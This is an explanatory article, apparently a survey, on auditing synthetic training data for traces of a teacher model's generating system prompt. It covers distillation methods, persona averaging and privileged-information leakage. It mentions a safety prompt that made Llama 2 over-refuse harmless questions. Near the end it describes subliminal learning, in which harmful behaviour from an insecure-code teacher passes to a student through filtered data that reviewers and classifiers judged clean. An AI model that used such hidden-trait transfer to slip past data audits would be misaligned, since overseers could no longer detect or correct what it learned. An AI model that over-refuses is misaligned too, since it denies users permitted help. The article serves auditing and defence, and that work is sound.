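# Auditing synthetic training data for traces of the teacher model's system prompt

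## How a teacher's instructions enter another model's training data

Synthetic training data is text that one language model, the teacher, writes and another, the student, learns from. The student is often a copy of the teacher or a successor to it. The teacher usually writes under instructions that set a persona, a tone or a format. Developers usually delete these instructions before training, but their effects on the text remain. The student can therefore learn a habit that made sense only under an instruction it never received. An audit of synthetic data tries to find such habits and trace them to their source.

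The teacher's instructions mostly come in a system prompt. A chat model takes its input as a series of labelled turns, and the system prompt comes before the user's first message and gives guidelines for the whole conversation. Companies that run chatbots use it to set who the assistant is and what it must not do. A system prompt that is in the teacher's input while it writes training data is called the generating prompt.

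Developers write generating prompts partly to get variety. In *Orca 2* (2023), Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues trained small models at Microsoft Research on answers from larger ones such as GPT-4. They note that using N system instructions with M kinds of question yields M × N kinds of answer. PersonaHub, the Tencent collection behind the survey data in *Polypersona* (2025), applies the same idea with one billion personas. A prompt can also improve the answers. When Mitra and colleagues gave GPT-4 the five sentences of a story in scrambled order under four different instructions, it found the right order only under the one that spelled out a five-step procedure. Developers also write prompts for safety. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers put lines such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of hostile questions to get safer answers than the model gave by default.

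### One record, from prompt to training pair

Suppose a company wants a model that explains school science well. It gives the teacher a generating prompt: "You are a cheerful tutor for teenagers. Explain one step at a time and finish with a joke." It then asks, "Why does ice float?" The teacher answers that water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the water around it, and ends with a pun about icebergs. The stored record now contains the prompt, the question and the response.

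The company then filters the responses. It may drop near-duplicates, check the answer against a textbook, or run a reward model, which is a separate model that gives each response a numerical score for quality. None of these checks tests for the pun unless someone has added one that does, and a reward model that gives higher scores to a friendly tone may even favor responses with the pun.

The company then deletes the prompt, and published pipelines do this openly. Deliberative alignment, a method for teaching models to reason about safety rules, starts by showing the teacher the relevant policies. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how developers then discard the policies and filter the remaining data with a reward model. Deletion is central to the method Mitra and colleagues call Prompt Erasing. They replaced the detailed instructions behind GPT-4's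 answers with one generic paragraph about a cautious assistant, so that the student would have to work out which strategy suited which task.

In the invented example, the training pair contains only the question, without the system prompt, and a response that ends in a pun. Nothing in the question explains the pun.

Some developers keep the system prompt in the training record, which gives the student model a chance to tie the style to the instruction, but this is a weak safeguard against the style appearing without the prompt. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes making two records for each reasoning problem. One contained the problem and its original response. The other contained the problem, a system prompt that called for reflection and verification, and a response from DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. DeepSeek trained an intermediate model on both kinds of record and then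 put it through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model learned to blend the two styles "even in the absence of explicit system prompts". DeepSeek wanted that outcome and used such intermediate models to write data for the final model. An auditor who searched that data for the original prompt could easily find no trace of it.

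### Four routes to the student

To compare the routes, let $c$ be the generating prompt, $x$ the question and $y$ the response, a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given everything before it.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on stored responses.** This is the route of the tutor example. The teacher samples $y$ with $c$ and $x$ in its input, and training adjusts the student to minimize

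$$-\sum_t \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The student receives the question and the response. It does not receive the responses that the filter rejected or the system prompt $c$, which shaped every token of $y$ but does not appear in the formula. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide to these methods, notes that the student moves towards each token in proportion to how unlikely it was to produce that token. This is awkward for an auditor because the tokens that the student would not have written include those that are there only because of the prompt. In the example, training therefore pushes the student harder towards the pun than towards the physics.

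In **context distillation**, developers who want a prompt's effect train a model to behave without the prompt as a prompted copy of it does. Askell, Bai and colleagues introduced the technique at Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their prompt consisted of fourteen example conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, and they trained a model on text from a large general corpus to match the prompted model's next-token probabilities. Snell, Klein and Zhong extended the technique to task instructions, worked reasoning and examples in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022). On ten language tasks, their student model, which received no instructions, improved from 9.0 to 34.7 on a measure of word overlap with reference answers. The teacher, which had the instructions, scored 43.4.

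The usual objective is to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The student receives the text and, in many versions, the teacher's probabilities for each next token, but not $c$. If developers sample responses from the prompted teacher and train on the words alone, the procedure is SFT with the prompt deleted, and it differs from the tutor example only in intent. Askell and colleagues' version is stranger for an auditor, because the training text came from an ordinary corpus, not a prompted model, and the prompt influenced only the probabilities.

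Training a student to reproduce a prompt's effects saves the space and computation that a long prompt takes up in every conversation. Snell and colleagues' student needed about one eleventh of the tokens that its teacher did. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) call safety and alignment prompts "prime candidates" for this kind of training, since they otherwise have to stay in the input for as long as the model is in service.

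**On-policy distillation.** The student writes the responses and the teacher corrects them word by word. Thinking Machines Lab compares SFT on a teacher's responses to watching a grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of your own moves. The lightest version, and the commonest in earlier work according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), uses only the token that the student actually chose. Its score is

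$$r_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the student, answering the question about ice, starts a sentence with "Funnily". If the tutor-prompted teacher gives that word a probability of 0.20 and the student gave it 0.02, the score is log 10, about 2.3, and training makes the word more likely. The student receives the question, its own draft and the scores. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) calls information that only the teacher has "privileged", and a generating prompt fits that description.

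In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) used this route to build system prompts into several small models. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answered 59.4% of a set of medical questions correctly with no prompt and 66.4% with an optimized medical prompt in its input. After 50 training steps, it reached 76.3% without the prompt, compared with 71.0% for ordinary context distillation. The route can therefore transfer the useful part of a prompt efficiently, but these accuracy figures don't measure how much of the prompt's style the model also learned.

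On-policy distillation may be more selective than SFT in what it passes on. Song and Zheng observe that when training scores only the sampled token, an alternative that the teacher favors but the student almost never writes gets little direct correction. The student might therefore not learn a phrase it never uses, while a mild existing tendency to joke would grow. This matters in practice because Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers report using on-policy distillation or something close to it.

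**Reuse of an earlier model's output.** A rollout is a response that a model samples during reinforcement learning. Developers often save the best rollouts and use them in the next round of SFT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a closely related method called rejection sampling, in which developers generate several completions per question, rank them with a reward model, and fine-tune on the top ones. DeepSeek-R1's training reused output on a large scale. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an early version of the model wrote about 600,000 training examples, and DeepSeek then started again from the base model and trained it on a set that included them. The new model did not inherit the early version's weights, but it could still pick up that version's habits of expression from the examples.

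Preference data, which consists of responses to the same question with a judgment about which is better, works similarly. The public dataset *UltraFeedback* (2023) contains completions from a pool of different models. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains that each question got four responses, that GPT-4 scored them, and that the popular version of the dataset pairs the top response ("chosen") with a random one of the other three ("rejected"). If one of the models was told to adopt a persona and the judge scored its responses highly, the persona's mannerisms accumulate among the chosen responses, which the student is then trained to favor.

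A student on the reuse route receives an earlier model's responses, perhaps with a verdict attached, but not the prompts or rewards that formed that model. There may also be no prompt left to delete, because the earlier model can already write in the prompted style without one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a loop of this kind behind the frequent use of goblin metaphors by its GPT-5 models.

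### Wanted effects, artifacts and the teacher's own habits

In the tutor example, if the student explains photosynthesis one step at a time and ends with a pun, the generating prompt has had its intended effect. If a law firm asks the same student to summarize a lease and the summary ends with a pun, that pun is an artifact, meaning a feature that the generating prompt caused and that the developers did not want in general use. Whether a feature is an artifact depends on where it appears and what the developers intended, so an audit cannot decide this from the text alone.

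A single instruction can have both intended effects and side effects. Meta's safety prompt made Llama 2's answers to hostile questions safer, as intended, but it also made some answers vaguer, because the model raised generic concerns, and it led to more refusals of harmless questions. Meta therefore used the method only on hostile questions, and kept a prompted answer only when a reward model scored it above the model's original answer. This filter is sensible for overall quality but less effective at removing artifacts, because an answer that is much safer and slightly preachy still passes.

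Students also pick up habits that no prompt specified. In *CoT-Proxy* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen3 model on a teacher's reasoning for tasks in everyday apps. Before training, 98% of the student's reasoning blocks contained the word "Wait". Afterwards, the student almost never used it and opened 85% of its early blocks with the teacher's phrase, "The user wants". This phrase appears to be the teacher's ordinary way of starting to reason, rather than part of a persona. A student trained on the teacher's actions without its reasoning kept its original wording.

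An audit has to separate the prompt's effects from the teacher's own habits because the remedies differ. If the tutor prompt caused the puns, the company can cut one sentence from the prompt and generate the data again. If the teacher makes puns whatever the prompt contains, new data from the same teacher will have them too, and the company needs a different teacher or a filter. An auditor can check by putting the same questions to the teacher without the prompt. Often both sources contribute, since an instruction may amplify a tendency the teacher already had.

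How often a student shows a behavior, such as making puns, is alone a poor guide to whether its teacher was trained or prompted to show it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports on 75 students of teachers that were trained to show a known behavior and 12 students of teachers that were prompted to show one. The students were trained on their teachers' responses, with the prompts left out of the data. For the comparison, the paper uses versions of the students that showed the planted behavior about as often as a reference teacher did, and such versions were available in both groups.

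### What an audit can examine

The generating prompt is the easiest thing to inspect, if anyone kept it. Each instruction in it suggests something to look for. For example, an auditor who finds "finish with a joke" can check the last lines of responses. Auditors should request more than system prompts, because developers can put the same guidance elsewhere. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher gets a marking rubric inside the user's message, while the student gets the question and no system prompt.

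An auditor can next examine the data by counting words, comparing responses written under different prompts and reading samples. How much this reveals depends on the training method. SFT leaves text written by the teacher, whereas on-policy distillation leaves only the student's own drafts, and the teacher's influence is in scores that the developers may not have saved. Even in principle, reading the data can't reveal every trait, because in subliminal learning a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection with it.

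An auditor can date the appearance of a habit using the training run's saved versions of the student, its rewards and its record of which data went in when. An auditor with enough computing power can also repeat a small part of the run with one thing changed. LoRA reduces the computing power needed by leaving the original weights fixed and training only small added matrices, so that a weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, with $B$ and $A$ far smaller than $W$. However, LoRA can also learn less than full fine-tuning. In Thinking Machines Lab's mathematics experiments, it trailed full fine-tuning by 13% after SFT and by 6% after on-policy distillation. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found that it often limits forgetting but also learns less of the new material. The absence of puns in a LoRA student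 is therefore weaker evidence that the training data doesn't teach them than their absence in a fully fine-tuned student.

The last of the four is the finished student, which anyone with access can question without a system prompt, on topics far from the training data. It is the only one that directly shows whether a habit reaches users, and often the only one available to outsiders. Developers can examine more. In the goblin case, OpenAI could examine the prompt, the fine-tuning data, the rewards and the live model together.

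## How style instructions become the student's default habits

If the tutor in the earlier example had written every record, the student would become a tutor. Real training sets are more mixed. A company might generate a tenth of its data with a playful persona and the rest with a plain prompt, then delete both prompts and shuffle the records together. The records no longer show which answers were playful on request, so the student learns to answer everyone with some of that playfulness. How playful it becomes depends on the persona's share of the data, which questions the persona answered, and the training method.

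### The student learns an average

Let $s$ be the generating prompt behind a record. (The earlier formulas used $c$ for a single fixed prompt; here the prompt varies.) Among the records for a question $x$, a share $P(s \mid x)$ came from prompt $s$, and under that prompt the teacher writes response $y$ with probability $p_T(y \mid x, s)$. SFT minimizes the cross-entropy, which for this question is

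$$-\sum_s P(s \mid x) \sum_y p_T(y \mid x, s)\, \log p_{\text{student}}(y \mid x).$$

The student's term does not contain $s$, so the sum over prompts collapses into one distribution:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, p_T(y \mid x, s).$$

The loss then equals the entropy of $p$, which training cannot change, plus $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{student}})$. That divergence is zero only when the student reproduces $p$. The ideal student is therefore a weighted average of the teacher under all its prompts. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same average for a teacher that receives hidden worked solutions. The argument also covers a style that developers set with a steering vector, a direction added to the teacher's internal activations, since $s$ can stand for anything the student does not receive.

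Suppose the persona uses the word "shenanigans" in 5% of its responses, and the teacher otherwise uses it in 0.1%. If the persona wrote 10% of the data, the student's rate is

$$0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.001 = 0.0059.$$

The unprompted student uses the word in 0.59% of its responses, about six times the base rate. Nobody would notice this in a single conversation, but in a million conversations, the word would appear in 5,900 instead of 1,000.

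If the persona wrote a share $w$ of the data and uses a word $k$ times as often as the plain teacher, the student uses it $1 + w(k-1)$ times as often as the plain teacher. A small share of persona data can therefore greatly increase the student's use of a word that the plain teacher rarely uses. For example, if the plain teacher used "shenanigans" in one of every 100,000 responses and the persona used it in one of every 20, a 1% persona share would multiply the rate by about 51.

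A student that learns this average answers plainly most of the time and occasionally answers as the persona would, rather than being slightly playful in every answer. This follows from the token-by-token version of the formula that Yang and colleagues use, in which the weights $P(s \mid x, y_{<t})$ depend on what the student has already written. In the example, the persona accounts for 0.0050 of the word's 0.0059 probability, so once the word has appeared, the weight on the persona rises from 10% to 85%. The rest of the response should then show the persona's other habits. This is useful to an auditor because mannerisms that often appear together in responses may well come from the same prompt.

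Real students only approximate the average because they have limited capacity and finite data. The weights in that average are also based on the records that survive filtering. A filter that keeps playful answers twice as often as plain ones raises the persona's share from 10% to 18% and the word's rate to 0.99%. Rewards in later reinforcement learning can raise that rate further.

### The habit follows the questions

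So far the persona has answered a random tenth of all questions. But developers often have a reason to match a persona to a topic, such as using a tutor persona for science questions. Suppose science makes up a tenth of the questions, and the persona answered 82% of those and 2% of the rest. Its overall share is still 10%.

| Questions | Persona's share | Responses with the word |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 82% | 4.1% |
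| Everything else | 2% | 0.2% |
| All | 10% | 0.59% |

The student now uses the word 41 times as often as the plain teacher on science questions, but only twice as often on other questions. An auditor who reads 1,000 of the student's answers to general questions should expect to find the word in two of them, compared with one for the plain teacher, a difference too small to count as evidence. In 1,000 answers to science questions, the auditor should expect to find it in 41.

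Features other than topic can also trigger the habit. If the persona's questions were shorter than the others, more informal, or mostly in Spanish, those features also carry information about $s$, and a student that minimizes its loss will use them.

Most questions in a real training set appear once, with one response, so the student has to estimate $P(s \mid x)$ from other questions that resemble $x$. The formula does not specify which questions a neural network treats as similar. It also does not predict what happens on questions unlike any in the training data, where only testing the student can show whether the habit fades or spreads.

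### When training favors one style

SFT leads to averaging because it in effect minimizes the forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student})$, which is large whenever the student gives a low probability to something the teacher writes. The on-policy method of Ye and colleagues minimizes the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{teacher})$, which is large when the student writes something the teacher would not. In their review *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) explain that minimizing the forward divergence pushes a student to cover all the teacher's modes (its distinct ways of answering), while minimizing the reverse pushes it to settle on one.

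People usually explain this by the student's limited capacity: a small model that can't imitate two styles has to either smear itself across both or pick one. When several prompts lie behind the training signal, though, the two directions have different optima even for a student of unlimited capacity. Minimizing the average reverse divergence, $\sum_s P(s \mid x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, s))$, gives

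$$q(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_s p_T(y \mid x, s)^{P(s \mid x)}.$$

This distribution is a geometric mean, whereas SFT gives an arithmetic one. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) call it a reverse-KL barycenter in *DemoPSD* and use one to blend a teacher's predictions with the student's own wherever the two disagree strongly.

We can compare the persona and the plain teacher numerically by whether a response opens with a joke. The persona opens with one 99% of the time, and the plain teacher does so 1% of the time.

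| Persona's share of the data | Student opens with a joke, forward divergence | Student opens with a joke, reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| 70% | 69.6% | 86.3% |

The majority style becomes more common and the minority style becomes rarer. With the same treatment, "shenanigans" has a rate of 0.15%, compared with 0.59% under SFT. Reverse-KL training should therefore weaken the style of a small persona slice and reinforce that of a large one.

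A real training run may not reach these optima. Ye and colleagues compute the divergence only over the 256 tokens that are most likely under the student at each position. If a persona's pet word is not among them, training does not directly raise its probability, much as when training scores only the sampled token.

An auditor can't tell the direction of the divergence from the label "on-policy". In the original method of on-policy self-distillation, a model with extra information teaches a copy of itself that lacks that information. According to Robert and Qader, this method applies the forward divergence to the student's own drafts because its developers found that this worked best. It also caps how much any one vocabulary item can add to the loss, which should limit the pull of a single distinctive word.

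Ye and colleagues also compared the side effects of on-policy and ordinary context distillation. They used each method to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student on a 7-billion-parameter teacher that had a safety prompt, then tested the students on medical questions. The on-policy student scored about four points higher. On-policy training seems to disturb unrelated abilities less.

### Evidence that students inherit style

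The clearest evidence that students take on their teachers' manner comes from Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They first tested whether a classifier can tell which model wrote a text. They collected 11,000 responses to the same questions from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They then fine-tuned a text-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, to identify the source, using 10,000 responses per model. It was right about 97.1% of the remaining responses, compared with 20% for guessing.

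To find out what gave the models away, they altered the responses and trained the classifier again on the altered text.

| Text the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, punctuation removed | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting marks only, with the words masked | 73.1% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
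| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Vocabulary alone identifies the source in most cases, even when the words are shuffled, so auditors can detect it by counting words. Having a second model rewrite the data does not remove every trace of the source. Something in what the models mention, or in the order they mention it, remains even after a complete change of wording or language.

Sun and colleagues also tested how fine-tuning on a teacher's responses affects a classifier's ability to tell models apart. When they fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. They also fine-tuned two copies of a single base model, Qwen2.5 7B, one on responses from Llama's chat version and the other on responses from Gemma's. A classifier could tell these two students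 apart 98.9% of the time.

Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that style passes to the student through the data. The second is weaker by itself because it shows that the two students differ, but not that each resembles its own teacher. A classifier trained on the teachers' text and tested on the students' would measure that resemblance more directly.

The bigger limitation for an audit of generating prompts is that Sun and colleagues compared teachers, not prompts. Their closest test was to add an instruction and check whether the source was still recognizable. With four smaller chat models, asking for one paragraph of at most 100 words lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%. A teacher's own habits evidently survive some changes of instruction. The averaging argument gives good reason to expect a student to pick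 up a persona's habits in the same way as a teacher's, because the loss is computed the same way for both. But a tutor persona may differ from the plain teacher much less than Llama differs from Gemma, and its trace would then be fainter than these percentages suggest.

Student models also inherit only some of their teachers' habits. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tried to tell students from their teachers using a classifier that combined features such as length, formatting, grammar, vocabulary and meaning.

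| Teacher and student | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | 74.6% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | 99.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 2 2B | 77.9% |

These figures are consistent with Sun and colleagues' findings, because a student can move a long way towards its teacher and still keep enough of its own habits to be recognizable. But the figures do mean that auditors can't rule out a suspected teacher just because its alleged student doesn't sound like it.

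Modarres and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on mathematics problems for two chat models, then scaled each adapter's effect from 5% to 100%. The adapted models became steadily easier to tell from the originals as adapter strength rose. Neighboring strengths were much harder to tell apart, and for Llama, accuracy was mostly close to chance. The experiment used no persona, so training on mathematics was enough to shift how a model writes. A change in a student's style after fine-tuning is a reason to look for a generating prompt, but it is weak evidence that there was one.

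A model's habits also show more clearly in some tasks than in others. When Modarres and colleagues used a classifier to identify which of eight models had written a text, it was right 95.3% of the time for arguments and advice but 35.9% for rewriting tasks, where chance was 12.5%. A task that fixes the content and structure of the answer leaves little room for a model's habits. An auditor who wants to elicit a habit should ask for advice or a story, then check separately whether it also appears in the constrained work that customers care about.

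### Students that cite what they never saw

In on-policy self-distillation, the hidden context is often much more specific than a persona. The teacher copy receives the worked solution to each problem, and the student copy receives only the problem. Failures are easier to spot than with a style instruction because the student's output sometimes mentions the hidden material outright. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct this way and then gave it a question about average prices. Its output broke off mid-calculation with "the reference solution says" and began to express doubt about the answer, even though the input contained no reference solution.

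Such references became more frequent throughout 100 training steps. Accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The researchers call the problem privileged information leakage, and they trace it to the loss. With $r$ for the hidden solution, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{average teacher} \,\|\, \text{student}) + I(Y_t; R \mid X, Y_{<t}).$$

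The second part is the mutual information between the next token and the hidden solution $r$, which measures how much the teacher's choice of words depends on $r$. The student cannot reduce it, because it never receives $r$. Its effect on the student's weights cancels out on average, but training uses only a few examples at a time, and each example pushes the student towards the solution to its own problem. Early in training, what the examples have in common outweighs these pushes, and the student improves. Once the student is close to the average teacher, what remains is mostly the example-specific pushes, which teach it to guess hidden solutions from the wording of problems.

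The training curves fit this account. The gap between teacher and student leveled off after a few steps, but kept shrinking in a comparison run where a separate teacher received the same input as the student. *CEPO* (2026) reports a similar decline. Two self-distillation methods that give the teacher privileged information left models below their untrained baseline on four of five benchmarks.

If the teacher generated every record with the same system prompt, its words hold no information about which prompt was used, so the second term is zero and the student can in principle match the teacher exactly. If the pipeline draws each record's persona at random from a large collection, the second term is no longer zero. The student may then start to memorize which questions went with which persona, as well as learning the average.

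Leakage can also begin in the data, before any student is trained. In *IdeaAnchor*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write research proposals with a hidden guide in its input. The guide, drawn from a real published paper, listed what a good proposal should contain. With no precautions, all 50 sampled outputs referred to the guide, which makes them useless as training examples for a student that won't have it. After the researchers reworded the prompt to present the guide as the model's own expertise, none of 50 outputs referred to it.

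This fix is useful to developers, but it removes only the visible trace of the hidden guide, not its influence. A judge model found that the reworded prompt's outputs met all the guide's criteria, compared with 84% for the outputs that mentioned the guide openly. An auditor who searched only for phrases such as "the rubric says" would therefore pass this data as clean. The fix is also a persona instruction, so it may leave its own trace, a confident expert tone. Chen and colleagues measured leakage in the generated data but not in the trained student.

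Some prompts encourage leakage by asking the teacher to refer to their contents. In one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, the prompt gave the teacher lessons from earlier mathematics problems and told it to "explain what part of experience you use". A student trained to match that teacher may learn to mention such lessons even though its own input contains none.

### How much of the change comes from the hidden context

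Auditors can easily attribute too much to hidden context. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with several versions of the same teacher. A teacher with a polished solution improved the student by 3.1 points over the untrained model, compared with 1.8 points for a teacher with no solution and 1.7 for one with the answer to a different problem. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no solution was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, giving the teacher a complete reasoning trace did add 2.0 points halfway through training, compared with the version without one.

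The student could learn from a teacher with no solution because the teacher was set to reason at length before answering, and it scored drafts that the student had written with that setting off. Anyone who compared the student only with the untrained model would have credited the solutions with gains that mostly had other causes. An auditor could make the same mistake by attributing a student's tic to the teacher's system prompt. To avoid this, the auditor can train a control student by the same recipe but with a teacher that lacks the instruction under test.

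In *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Davion and Rui (2026) asked which features of the hidden context matter most. They trained 27 LoRA students of Qwen2.5-7B, one for each combination of three datasets, three kinds of content and three sources. The content was a worked demonstration, feedback on an attempt or a rephrasing of the question. It came from a larger model, the student's own base model with a check for correct answers, or the base model without that check. For each student, they measured drift, which is how far the trained model diverged from the original.

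Content affected drift more than source did. With the source held fixed, the content that caused the most drift per token typically caused 7.2 times as much as the content that caused the least. With the content held fixed, the ratio between sources was typically 1.4. Content also had more influence on the direction of the weight changes, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 between students trained on the same kind of content and 0.26 between students that shared only a source (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions).

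For the first effect, the ratios shrink to 2.8 and 1.25 when measured over whole responses, because the students' average answer length ranged from 5 tokens in one condition to 622 in another. Answer length is itself a matter of style, so an auditor would probably want to know about some of this drift.

The study also gives a reason not to rely on accuracy tests. On the hardest mathematics set, the students' output distributions changed, but Davion and Rui could not detect any change in accuracy for eight of the nine kinds of context.

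The results apply to personas only by analogy. Davion and Rui did not test standing instructions such as system prompts, and they trained each student only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. If the pattern does carry over, an auditor with limited time should check what a generating prompt asks for before considering who wrote it.

### What happens when the prompt comes back

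A company that has trained a prompt into its model may keep using the prompt. The customer-service team may still have it in their configuration, or a user may ask for the persona by name. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that this often does harm, even though the student has already learned what the prompt contains.

Their most telling case is a Llama 3.2 3B model with a medical system prompt. Before training, the prompt raised the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 60.0% to 73.2%. After on-policy distillation, the model reached 74.8% without the prompt. Putting the prompt back lowered its accuracy to 65.3%, and the model got 15.7% of the questions it had answered correctly without the prompt wrong.

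Wang and colleagues tried 14 combinations of model and task, and in eight of them the returning context clearly lowered performance. The highest rate of harm came from a small navigation game, where a model lost 41.2% of the games it had won without hints. That figure overstates the harm, because the researchers played each game once per condition and sampled the moves at random, so a model could lose by chance a game it had previously won. The drop in its overall win rate, from 63.8% to 52.6%, is a fairer measure. The medical result does not have this weakness, because the model always chose its most likely next token.

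This happens because the training loss has no term for the student's behavior with the prompt, which depends on the same weights as its behavior without the prompt, so changing one disturbs the other. To correct this, Wang and colleagues add a penalty whenever the student's prompted predictions differ from its unprompted ones. For the Llama model, this raised accuracy with the prompt to 75.3% and cut the rate of harm to 1.6%, and harm fell in 12 of the 14 combinations. The penalty could reduce performance where the student still benefited from the prompt. In one game, it lowered the win rate with hints from 86.5% to 70.1%. All these results come from a single training run per setting.

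The experiments measured right answers and wins, so they don't show how restoring the original prompt affects a stylistic habit. A student that has learned to pun might pun twice as often with the prompt, or no more than before. An auditor can check this easily by running the same questions with and without the prompt, and should use tasks that call for long answers. When Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 student on a safety task, the larger ones wrote longer responses, and restoring the prompt harmed their performance more. The researchers suspect that small differences between the two conditions build up from one token to the next.

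## How a prompted trait passes through data that never mentions it

The habits described so far were visible in the training text. A developer who noticed the word "shenanigans" in the data could delete every response that contained the word. Such filtering doesn't work against subliminal learning, where the trait isn't visible in the data. The training loss measures only how well the student matches the teacher on the questions in the data, so it doesn't constrain how else the student changes.

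### Owls from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a chat model a system prompt that made it love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every response that was not a plain list of numbers in the requested format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining questions and responses, without the owl prompt. When they asked this student for its favorite animal, in many different wordings, it named the owl much more often than either the original model or a control student trained on numbers the model wrote without a system prompt.

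The size of the effect varies widely. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues repeated the experiment with a cat-loving teacher in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). The original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named cats 2.0% of the time, while the students averaged 67.7% over six runs. With the same model and an owl-loving teacher, Nief, Fu and colleagues measured a rise from 1.3% to only 10.9% in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). A love of dolphins did not transfer at all in their tests.

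Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step mathematical reasoning, and for traits more serious than a favorite animal. One teacher had been trained on insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers collected its reasoning on math problems and kept only what was correct and looked harmless. The student trained on this reasoning still gave harmful answers to open-ended questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

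Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed hidden references to the trait. They read many examples and asked language models to classify the data, but neither method reliably found the trait. Putting examples in a model's input instead of training on them did not reveal it either. In the number experiments on harmful behavior, they had already removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

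They also proved a theorem about why imitation can have such side effects. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and a little training then changes the teacher's weights by $\Delta$. On a given input, this changes the teacher's output by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by $\varepsilon J^\top J \Delta$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The overlap between the two changes is

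$$\Delta^\top \big(\varepsilon J^\top J \Delta\big) = \varepsilon \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input was. If the two models start from different weights, the student has a different $J$ and the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem covers a single small step and gives its direction but not its size. It also doesn't directly apply to the owl experiment, because a system prompt changes the teacher's behavior without changing its weights, so $\Delta$ is zero.

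### The system prompt as a vector

Blank and colleagues offer an explanation that does cover prompted teachers. For each token, a language model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. They propose that the cat prompt works mostly by adding roughly the same steering vector to this stream, whatever the question, and that the student learns to add the vector without the prompt.

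To test this, they measured two vectors. Let $h$ be a model's activations at one layer, usually at the marker that opens the model's answer, and average over many number questions $x$:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{original}}(\text{cat prompt}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big],$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big].$$

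The cat vector is the shift that the prompt causes in the original model. A second vector is the shift that training causes in the student. The two became increasingly aligned as training went on. For a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the cosine similarity between its shift and the cat vector stayed at about 0.1.

Alignment alone does not show that the vector causes the preference, so Blank and colleagues also intervened on it.

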